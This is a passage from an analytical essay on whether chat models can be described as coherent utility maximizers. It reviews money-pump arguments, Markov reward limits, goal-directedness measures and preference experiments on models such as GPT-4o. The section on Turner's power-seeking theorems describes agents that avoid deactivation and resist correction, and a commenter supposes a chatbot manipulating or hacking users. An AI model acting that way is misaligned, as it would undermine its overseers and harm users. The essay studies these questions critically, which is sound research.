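GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so Andrews considers measures of how badly a model fails. One is the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, we shrink every budget by the same factor when deciding what the model could have afforded, until the contradictions disappear. In the example, a factor just below 0.75 makes every rejected bundle unaffordable, so the index is 0.75. Consistent choices have an index of 1, but inconsistent choices can too, when some rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. Andrews proves that such coincidences have probability zero if the tester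 draws the prices at random from continuous distributions. The proof also assumes that the model spends its whole budget and responds only to the prices and budget of the current problem.

A stricter test covers choices under uncertainty. The model buys securities that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain tomorrow. To pass, its purchases at different prices must fit one set of probabilities and one utility function for money. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a theorem like Afriat's for this case in 2015.

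Andrews points out that this standard may be too narrow. It excludes people who expect to need more money if it rains, since money is worth more to them in that state. It also excludes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which some would want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Economists have weaker tests that allow for each of these. Andrews also stresses that a model can pass every test and still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function.

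### Money pumps

Suppose an agent would pay a cent each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. Someone who repeatedly offers it these trades in that order can keep taking its money. Money-pump arguments conclude from such cases that inconsistent agents end up worse off, and the first step of the AI-risk argument that Shah criticized relies on these arguments.

These arguments need their own outcome map, in which an outcome consists of what the agent ends up with and how much money it has left. More money must be better, and the route the agent took must not matter. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco.

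If the agent cares only about the city and the money, it has lost $150 for nothing. If it cares about the whole journey, as Ngo points out, it may like going round in circles. AI Impacts makes the same point with an airline that tells a traveller "Aha, I money pumped you!" The traveller isn't worried, because he paid the money to take the trips.

Money stands for anything the agent values, and it is a substantial assumption that a chat model loses something it values when it pays. A model that writes "I'll pay a dollar" in a role-play has added tokens to the history, but nothing about those tokens makes them a loss to the model.

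In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that even agents who value money needn't maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the cited theorems and found that none states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

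Thornley mainly argued against completeness. Someone may have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album because they are indifferent, or because they have a preferential gap, meaning the two are too hard to compare. If we add a dollar to the egg, an indifferent person will take it, but a person with a preferential gap may still have no preference. A utility function can't represent this second pattern, which is the same as in the example of the train with free coffee.

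An agent with such gaps can fall into a money pump. Suppose it has the egg with a dollar and has no preference between this and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. It might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone. He argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. He also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

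Shah replied that theorems always have assumptions and that a plain English summary can't list them all. He also offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every switch between possible worlds and never pays a positive total for a sequence of switches that returns it to where it started. If this agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it won't go from world 3 back to world 1, even for free, since the three switches would then form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness is doubtful, though he thought critics had already made that point in other words. By the end, they mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

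I think Thornley is right about the theorems, and his example matters for testing chat models. An agent that follows his rule may choose the egg over the album in a new conversation, but must refuse to swap the album for the egg if it has already given up the egg plus a dollar. These choices look inconsistent if the outcome map ignores earlier offers, although the agent never loses anything it values. Including earlier offers in the map makes the choices consistent, but the test then begins to lose its content, as tests on whole histories do.

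### Reward that depends on a limited state

Another restriction limits what each step's reward may depend on. In reinforcement learning, a Markov reward depends on the current state, and possibly on the action and the next state, but not on how the agent reached the current state. If the state is the whole history, this is no restriction. For a chat model, the state might instead be only the user's latest message.

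In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. To express a set of acceptable policies, the reward has to make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, no Markov reward can express the task of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four.

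A similar case is a chat model that should use either British or American spellings but not mix them. Suppose the reply contains two words that are each spelled differently in British and American English, and the state records only which word comes next. For "both British" to score higher than "American, then British", the British spelling of the first word must have a higher reward than the American one. For "both American" to score higher than "British, then American", the British spelling must have a lower reward. No reward function can meet both conditions. Adding the spelling style of the first word to the state solves the problem.

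These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found that a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. The share was higher when acceptable policies had to beat the unacceptable ones but didn't all have to be equally good. Their algorithm quickly determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. The results assume a finite environment and deterministic policies.

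*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that any single deterministic policy that looks only at the state has a suitable reward, which is +1 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other. This is the construction from the deterministic proof with states in place of histories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to have a suitable reward. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to those lists and no others. The "both British" and "both American" policies fail this condition because any lists that permit both policies also permit mixtures of the two.

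The claim that a chat model maximizes a Markov reward is therefore vacuous for a deterministic model that uses only the information in the state. It has content for a model that also uses earlier text, because such a model may choose differently in the same state, and the claim then requires both choices to be optimal. But a model often should use earlier text. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert in the tenth, a reward that depends only on the latest message can't favour a nut-free dessert for this user and almond cake for another user who sends the same request.

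*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about what counts as a goal, a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's and the fifth is temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same step before two possible futures only multiplies the difference in their utility by a discount factor. The spelling task violates this, since a British second word is better after a British first word and worse after an American one. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards also can't encode goals involving options an agent can't compare, which again excludes Thornley's agents.

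### Future states of the world

Many people who made money-pump arguments had in mind preferences over states of the world, which are snapshots of everything at one moment. If utility depends only on later states, an agent that pays to travel in a circle has wasted its money. Two replies that send a customer to the same shop also have the same utility if the rest of the world ends up the same.

But the rest of the world never ends up exactly the same. Ngo observes that the traveller comes back a little older, with new memories and perhaps a sunburn, so no choice ever offers exactly the same states as an earlier one. Chat models have a simple version of this problem. If a server stores the conversation, the later state of the world contains the transcript, and a utility function over states can reward any sequence of tokens. To make coherence testable, we have to leave the transcript out of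 the outcome, along with the user's memory of the exact words. Ngo concludes that coherence is a non-trivial claim only if we group states by the features that people consider important. He later became unsure whether his definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument.

Shah made a similar point to a reader who found it natural to expect an AI system to have preferences over states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works with any set of outcomes, so using states as the outcomes is an additional assumption. Shah doubted that this assumption would be enough unless the states were very coarse.

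He also objected that preferences over states leave out things an agent may care about. One of his examples is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest, even though the final state might look the same. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. No single state shows whether this has happened, because records can disappear or be false. He added that almost everyone cares to some extent about keeping rules or acting virtuously, and so has preferences about what happens along the way.

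The reader suggested a compromise in which a state's value may depend on time, but only in proportion to how long the state lasts. This excludes Shah's original construction of 1s and 0s, but it also assigns no value to the order in which the musician plays the notes.

For chat models, the most important preference of this kind may be honesty. Suppose a customer will arrive at the shop at five whether the model truthfully says it closes at six or falsely says it closes at seven. If the outcome includes only what happens to shops and customers, the two replies have the same utility. Under that definition, a model that always gives the true closing time, even when the lie would lead to slightly more sales, counts as making a mistake.

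## Limits on which utility functions count as an explanation

If we judge a chat model by outcomes alone, its refusal to lie can look like a mistake. We can avoid this by letting utility depend on whole histories again and restricting the functions in another way. The indicator utility still exists for every model, but it counts as an explanation only if it meets some further standard, such as being short.

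### How many bits a utility function saves

Suppose we want to send someone a record of a model's choices in as few bits as possible. A two-part code first states a rule, and then adds whatever the receiver needs to recover the exact choices from it:

total length = length of the rule + length of the choices, given the rule

If the rule gives a choice probability p, the second part needs about log₂(1/p) bits for that choice. A choice the rule predicts with certainty needs no bits, and one with probability 1/2 needs one bit. The rule explains something if the two parts together are shorter than a plain list of the choices.

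Take a chess program that has made 1,000 moves, each from 32 legal ones. A plain list needs 5 bits per move. The indicator utility needs the same list, to say which moves match, plus perhaps 50 bits for the instruction to pick whatever has the highest utility. "Win at chess" needs the rules of the game and a method for finding good moves. Suppose that these take 1,500 bits and typically give the program's actual move a probability of 1/2. With these invented figures, the totals in bits are:

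| Description | Rule | Moves, given the rule | Total for 1,000 moves | Total for 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Indicator utility | 5,050 | 0 | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| "Win at chess" | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 11,500 |

The middle columns are for 1,000 moves. "Win at chess" gives a shorter description than the plain list after 375 moves. The indicator never does, because it needs a new entry for every move. This is also why experimenters test fitted utility functions on choices they left out of the fitting.

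A constructed utility function can be short if the policy is short. The policy "Recommend whatever the user mentions first" takes one line, and so does a utility function that gives 1 for following it. But the maximizer's description is the policy's description plus the instruction to maximize, so it is never shorter.

The obvious exact description of a real chat model is its code and parameters, and the constructed utility function repeats all of it. A proper goal would have to predict the model's replies in fewer bits. "Give the answer the user will find most helpful" is short only for a reader who already knows what people find helpful. A program that had to encode that knowledge might be as large as the network.

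### Two replies to Shah

Fernandez used this standard in his reply to Shah. He counts a system's behaviour as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling the system as a maximizer. To predict the twitching robot, we can write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could also write one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one with a utility of 1. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more. Fernandez thinks this would also hold for a complicated pattern of twitches, as long as the pattern doesn't look aimed at anything.

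He offered a second standard, which depends on the observer. Someone with a chess program's source code could calculate its next move by hand, but asking what a player would do to win is usually quicker.

Shah answered that this proves too much. For many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Pursuing a goal may be our best model of a system only because we know so little about it. One reply was that the definition should also cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimizer.

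Shah's objection is a good objection to the second standard, but it doesn't apply to the first, since the shortest program for predicting a laptop is the same for Shah's relatives as for an engineer. The problem with the first standard is that no general method finds the shortest program. Another commenter raised a more practical problem. We would have to work out how a proposed AI system behaves before we could tell whether it is best modelled as a maximizer, and by then we could probably say directly whether it would deceive us.

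The Leike et al. co-author who raised the stopping problem also argued from complexity. A policy that is effectively random over histories is a look-up table larger than the physical universe, so nobody can build one. The systems people build must be much more regular, and he expected it to be hard to make them intelligent without also making them coherent in a more meaningful sense, closer to caring about states of the world.

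Shah pointed out that a randomly twitching robot is easy to build. He agreed with the commenter's broader point insofar as it was an argument about economic efficiency, which he had made elsewhere. The commenter had also compared an incoherent agent to a mathematician who gets everything right except for believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Shah thought having consistent beliefs was quite different from having a goal.

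The size argument shows that every real model is compressible, because a network has far fewer parameters than its table has rows. But a rule such as "recommend the first option" also compresses a table without involving a goal, so we need to compare the best goal with the best plain rule.

### Agents and devices

The same commenter recommended *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which makes this comparison by describing a system as either a device or an agent. A device is a rule that turns the inputs so far into an output. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, but makes errors at some rate. The utility function may depend on the whole history, so the preference domain stays wide.

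Many devices and many agents could produce a given behaviour. Let D be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the devices give to the behaviour, and G the same for the agents. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = G ÷ (G + D)

In the ideal version, a description ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the two-part code expressed as probabilities.

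Orseau and colleagues take three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The deterministic toy model resembles the thermostat, because the rule "write Yes, then stop" is about as simple as the goal "make the answer Yes".

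For their experiments, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the last move and the cell in front, which still allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agents had just four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each side gave to the path, so lower is better, and one unit is about 1.44 bits:

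| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route makes "agent" more than 900 times as probable as "device". Even the clumsy route to the blue balloon counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach. A path that headed for one balloon, then turned towards another, scored 92.1 for agents with one fixed goal, 64.5 for devices, and 30.3 for agents that may occasionally change goals.

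A constructed utility function for the circular path rewards exactly one of the 4^25 possible sequences of 25 moves. Specifying it takes 25 × log 4 = 34.7 units, almost twice the device's score. For the random path, specifying the exact sequence takes 138.6 units, and neither devices nor agents give a shorter description.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends, however, on what we penalize. If we penalize only program length, a device program can contain an agent and an interpreter to run it, so describing an agent as a device never takes a much longer program. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents' planning time is not penalized, everything starts to look like an agent, because any device can be rewritten as one. To compensate, they suggest penalizing agents for twice the length ℓ of their utility function, with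 a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

### Goal-directedness and the choice of variables

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they ask how well a utility function predicts a policy compared with pure chance. For a given utility function, they take the soft-optimal policies with every possible rationality parameter k (the inverse of β in the sampled proof). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the score of whichever one predicts best:

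score = the maximum over k of the expected sum, over the policy's choices, of [log π_k(choice) − log(1/n)]

Here π_k(choice) is the probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to the actual choice, and n is the number of options. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese does not change these scores, because k halves to compensate. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because k can be negative.

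If we don't know the utility function, we choose some target variables and take the highest goal-directedness score that any utility function of them achieves. Whether this score is informative depends on the variables we choose. MacDermott and colleagues note that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They avoid such overfitted utility functions by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables, and mention penalizing complex functions as an alternative.

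For example, suppose a shop is open half the time, the prompt tells the model which, and users go if and only if the model says it is open. We can score a truthful model and one that always says "open":

| What utility may depend on | Truthful model | Always says "open" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Whether the shop is open and whether the user goes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only whether the user goes | 0 | 0.69 |
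| Tomorrow's weather | 0 | 0 |

All four deterministic policies available to the model here get 0.69 in each of the first two rows. So leaving out the text isn't enough to give the claim content if the remaining variables reveal every choice. The third row separates the policies, but the truthful model seems to have no goal there because the variable leaves out the fact to which the model responds.

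The second row becomes informative once the model can choose its wording. Suppose there are ten ways to say each answer, and the truthful model always uses the same wording for each. The transcript then gives a score of log 20 = 3.0, while the outcome still gives 0.69. The difference measures the behaviour that no goal about shops and users can explain.

In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent on a small windy grid tried to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff. When the region was enlarged, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies did well and success became weaker evidence of a goal. The highest score across all utility functions stayed high, because the agent still walked to the nearest goal squares, as an agent that wanted only those squares would.

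The measure tends to favour narrow goals. It also requires trying other policies in the same environment, which for a chat model means testing them with real or simulated users. The calculation may be intractable for large problems. The scores apply only to the situations tested, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them into different situations.

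Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and a random walk looks the same as a search for cheese. This seems the weaker of their objections, because MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure gives every policy 0 in this case, read a low score as a lack of evidence.

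Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, a full stomach, or cheese now rather than later, and the grid alone doesn't show which. They also object that the method treats everything outside the agent as a random process. When two mice react to each other, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A user who learns to distrust a chat model creates the same difficulty.

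Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores only show how well a formal model fits a system. That is probably right, but it still leaves claims that could prove false, because once we fix the variables, the class of utility functions and the users, some policies score high and others don't.

### When the simplest explanation gets the goal wrong

All these methods assume something about how an agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens if we drop that assumption and trust simplicity alone. Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward fit any policy, including the greedy planner from the deterministic proof and its reversed version:

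| Planner | Reward | Assumption that excludes the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere | The planner responds to the reward |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's own action, 0 otherwise | Rewards depend on outcomes, not on matching the policy |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's own action, 0 otherwise | The planner seeks reward instead of avoiding it |

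The three degenerate pairs of planner and reward are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the policy. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since the planner outputs the policy when given the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, and each degenerate pair consists of that program and a few extra lines. If the policy takes a million bits, each degenerate pair might take a million and a few hundred.

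A sensible account of a person must also specify which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which people who have just looked at the last digits of their social security number offer more for goods if those digits are high. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify its exact size in every case, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this information goes beyond what the policy contains and so makes the sensible account longer than the degenerate ones.

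Even if we found the sensible pair, reversing both its planner and its reward would produce another of almost the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and is extremely bad at achieving them. If we assume nothing about the planner, a helper who acts on the inferred goals can't rule out a large loss. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

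This result is consistent with the chess example. The shortest program for a chess policy may well contain the goal of winning and a search for moves that achieve it. But we can also treat that whole program as the planner and set the reward to 0, as in the first degenerate pair. The program is equally short either way, so we can't use its length to determine which part of it is the reward.

For the same reason, other measures of simplicity don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even if we also count computing time, although two of them need a planner that can read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the first pair, and limiting only the planner's allows the other two. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we could use one degenerate pair in some situations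 and another in the rest.

What they call a normative assumption does help. This is an assumption about rewards or rationality that we can't infer from behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues make one by assuming that their agents usually take the best action. MacDermott and colleagues assume soft-optimality, but they allow k to be negative, so their basic measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

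A chat model that always recommends the first option may aim to recommend the best option but have a planner that overrates whatever comes first, or it may aim to name the first option. Both descriptions give the same policy, so choosing between them requires an assumption, and a developer who calls the habit a bug has already assumed the first description.

We could also look inside the system. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he holds the better hand. In the first case, her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second, from Bob's behaviour. We could read the code to find out which motive she has, but only if we know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents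 that chance.

### Whether a model's utility function is typical

Another way to be selective is to ask what a typical utility function would lead a model to do. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes it as a claim about "a wide variety of agents", while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) refers to agents with most possible final goals. The second version requires a way of counting goals.

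The researcher Alexander Turner counts the utility functions that favor each action by shuffling utilities among outcomes. Suppose that going left leads to one outcome, and going right lets the agent choose between two others. We can assign any three different utilities to these outcomes in six ways. The best outcome is on the right in four of the six, so a maximizer usually goes right. With 500 outcomes on the right, it goes right in 500 out of every 501 assignments. These fractions are the same for any set of different utilities, so we don't need to assume that utilities come from a particular distribution.

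Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a range of environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. He extends the result beyond perfect optimizers to "retargetable" procedures, which one can point at different goals by changing their parameters.

The theorems don't make power-seeking optimal by definition. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains counterexamples in which the move that gives an agent more power isn't more likely to be optimal. Turner still infers that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. This follows for a particular agent only if its utility function is typical.

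Most utility functions over transcripts favor full-length ones. In the toy model, which has a cap of three tokens, nine of the 13 possible transcripts are full-length. If we randomly assign 13 different utilities to them, the best transcript is full-length with probability 9/13 and the empty reply with probability 1/13. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and a cap of one hundred, a maximizer writes a full-length transcript for all but about one in ten thousand assignments. That transcript is almost always nonsense, because nearly all possible transcripts are. Real chat models write sentences and stop, so the utility functions that fit them are extremely atypical by this count.

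The tendency to write long replies comes only from treating END as the end of the transcript. Among "Yes", "No" and "very", each of which leaves four transcripts open, a typical utility function favours none. Turner himself says that instrumental convergence disappears for utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent from its coherence over such histories, even if we consider most utility functions instead of all of them.

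Turner and a commenter discussed a similar case, in which a chatbot's customer may close the browser window. If messages the bot writes after the window closes still count, the bot loses no options when the customer leaves, and Turner saw no goal that would be useful for most utility functions. The commenter thought that a sufficiently capable bot might still manipulate or hack the customer.

In a related exchange about a system that outputs text, a critic argued that simpler reward functions should get more weight. Turner answered that his theory can use any such weighting, but that he still expected no general tendency in this case. He said the critic would have to show where such a tendency came from.

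If utility depends on what happens to customers and shops, some replies may leave more outcomes open than others, and the counting argument can apply again. Applying it requires an outcome map, as the tests of coherence did, and a reason to think that training picks utility functions roughly as shuffling does. Turner notes that useful training processes are often retargetable, but a developer who can redirect a model's goals will redirect them towards short and polite answers. The rarity of such goals among shuffled functions is weak evidence of how likely that developer is to get them.

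## Experiments that test chat models' preferences on restricted domains

Researchers usually test a chat model's coherence by fixing a list of outcomes, asking the model to choose between them in many prompts, and checking whether one utility function fits the choices. The weakest tests require only that the choices fit a ranking of the outcomes. Stricter tests also require the utility of a gamble to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, utility to rise when an outcome improves, or the utility function to predict how hard the model works for a reward.

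In one early test, in 2023, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 choose from budget sets. Contradictory purchases of the kind Afriat's theorem excludes would have counted against the model. Andrews describes its compliance with this consistency requirement as high but imperfect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) objected that such studies cover only a few narrow scenarios. They replaced the bundles of goods with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from getting a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates Earth.

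### Choices between 500 described outcomes

Each prompt presents two descriptions, labeled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. The model must answer with one letter to say which state it would prefer. The outcome is the chosen description, regardless of its position or the rejected option, so choosing the kayak is the same outcome in all 499 pairs that include it.

For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They showed every pair in both orders and pooled the answers into one choice rate. Their main text reports on 23 models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An appendix lists 33 models. The smallest has half a billion parameters, and the largest with open weights has 405 billion.

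The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about all of them. The procedure starts with questions about a random selection of pairs and fits utilities to the answers. It then picks new pairs of outcomes that have close fitted utilities and have rarely come up, and fits again with the new answers.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a single number:

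probability of x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a horse has mean 1, a kayak has mean 0 and both have variance 1, the model picks the horse 76% of the time. If the horse's variance is 9, the rate drops to 62%. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't give each outcome its own variance.

Mazeika and colleagues report three results on coherence. Larger models were more decisive, with choice rates further from 50%. They also had fewer cycles among randomly sampled triads of outcomes. The rate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The fitted utilities also predicted choices in test data more accurately for larger models.

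A cycle rate below 1% is strong evidence of a ranking, but the ranking may be coarse. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, always prefers a higher grade, and chooses at random within a grade. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they share a grade. About 4% of triads do, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the overall cycle rate is just under 1%. The five grades would also predict about 90% of the model's choices on random pairs.

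### What the fit guarantees and what could have failed

Some set of means and variances always fits best, even if the answers are coin tosses, and the means can't form a cycle because numbers are ordered. So being able to fit utilities is not evidence of coherence. The evidence is that the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting more accurately than the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses.

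Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activations. The probes' accuracy increased with scale and approached that of the directly fitted utilities. The probes could have failed too, but the activations also encode what a description means, so a probe might rank an asteroid impact below a kayak whether or not the network uses that information to choose.

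Some of the paper's more striking numbers depend heavily on the form of the fitted curve. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives with

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

From such curves, they concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the curves for both countries have the same slope a, this exchange rate means that the utilities of equal numbers of Japanese and American lives differ by only a × ln 10 = 2.3a. The same slight preference therefore implies a larger exchange rate when the curves are flatter. For example, if a is 0.2 and every outcome has variance 1, the model would choose the Japanese lives over the same number of American lives only 63% of the time.

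The exchange-rate analysis also drops entities for which the logarithmic curve fits badly. An analysis of choices between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum later mostly excludes models that don't produce a consistent discount curve. GPT-4o's choices closely match a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount per month shrinks as the delay grows, but because of the exclusions, this analysis can't show how common consistent discounting is.

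The models had a real chance of failing the tests of rewording. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across seven languages, changes in punctuation and spelling, different phrasings of the question, and different labels for the options. They also asked the questions after long excerpts of software engineering work. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout, unlike randomly generated ones.

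Changing the persona has a much larger effect. When a model answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The claim of coherence therefore applies to a model in one role, usually the default assistant, and not to the network across all its roles.

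### Whether always picking "A" expresses indifference

Even large models sometimes pick the same letter when the order of the options is swapped. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option comes first. It takes the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both when the sum is $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. They add that, for many models, averaging over both orders made the utility model much better at predicting held-out choices.

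These six answers don't distinguish indifference from other explanations. GPT-4o might have a preferential gap between the money and the car. Or it might slightly prefer the car but have a stronger tendency to answer "A", which only a large difference in value can overcome. Averaging would cancel this tendency and so improve the fit in that case too, but it would record the weak preference for the car as a tie. Raising the sum from $3,000 in small steps would be more informative, because indifference should end at the first step.

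### Gambles and the expected-utility axioms

A model's ranking of outcomes does not determine how it values gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The fitting does not force these two numbers to agree, but the average difference between them shrank as models got larger.

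The same trend appeared with implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is. The error on these lotteries had a correlation of −0.68 with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

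A related test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that lead to two final ones with different probabilities. If a model values the starting situations as means to the final ones, their utilities should follow from the probabilities and the utilities of the final situations. How well the models' utilities fit this pattern also improved with scale. The fit became much worse when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, for instance by making hard work lower the chance of a promotion, so the good fit wasn't automatic.

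The lottery test does not exactly test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because the spacing between Thurstonian utilities comes from how often the model chooses one option over another. Suppose $0, $50 and $100 have fitted utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an even gamble between $0 and $100 has a fitted utility of 0.7. That is 0.2 above the gamble's expected utility of 0.5, but the model still ranks $50 above the gamble, which is consistent with the axioms and typical of a cautious investor. Conversely, a small average error can still reverse many choices between gambles of nearly equal value.

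*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies the four axioms directly to models' preferences between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Here a circle of preferences would violate transitivity, and a reversal like the one in Allais's puzzle would violate independence. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues' 2026 tests of these axioms found widespread violations, but substantially better compliance in models that used more tokens for reasoning. These findings are consistent with the lottery results in *Utility Engineering*, since one can count violations of an axiom even where the average error is small and falling. The effect of reasoning suggests that comparisons between models should hold the amount of reasoning constant.

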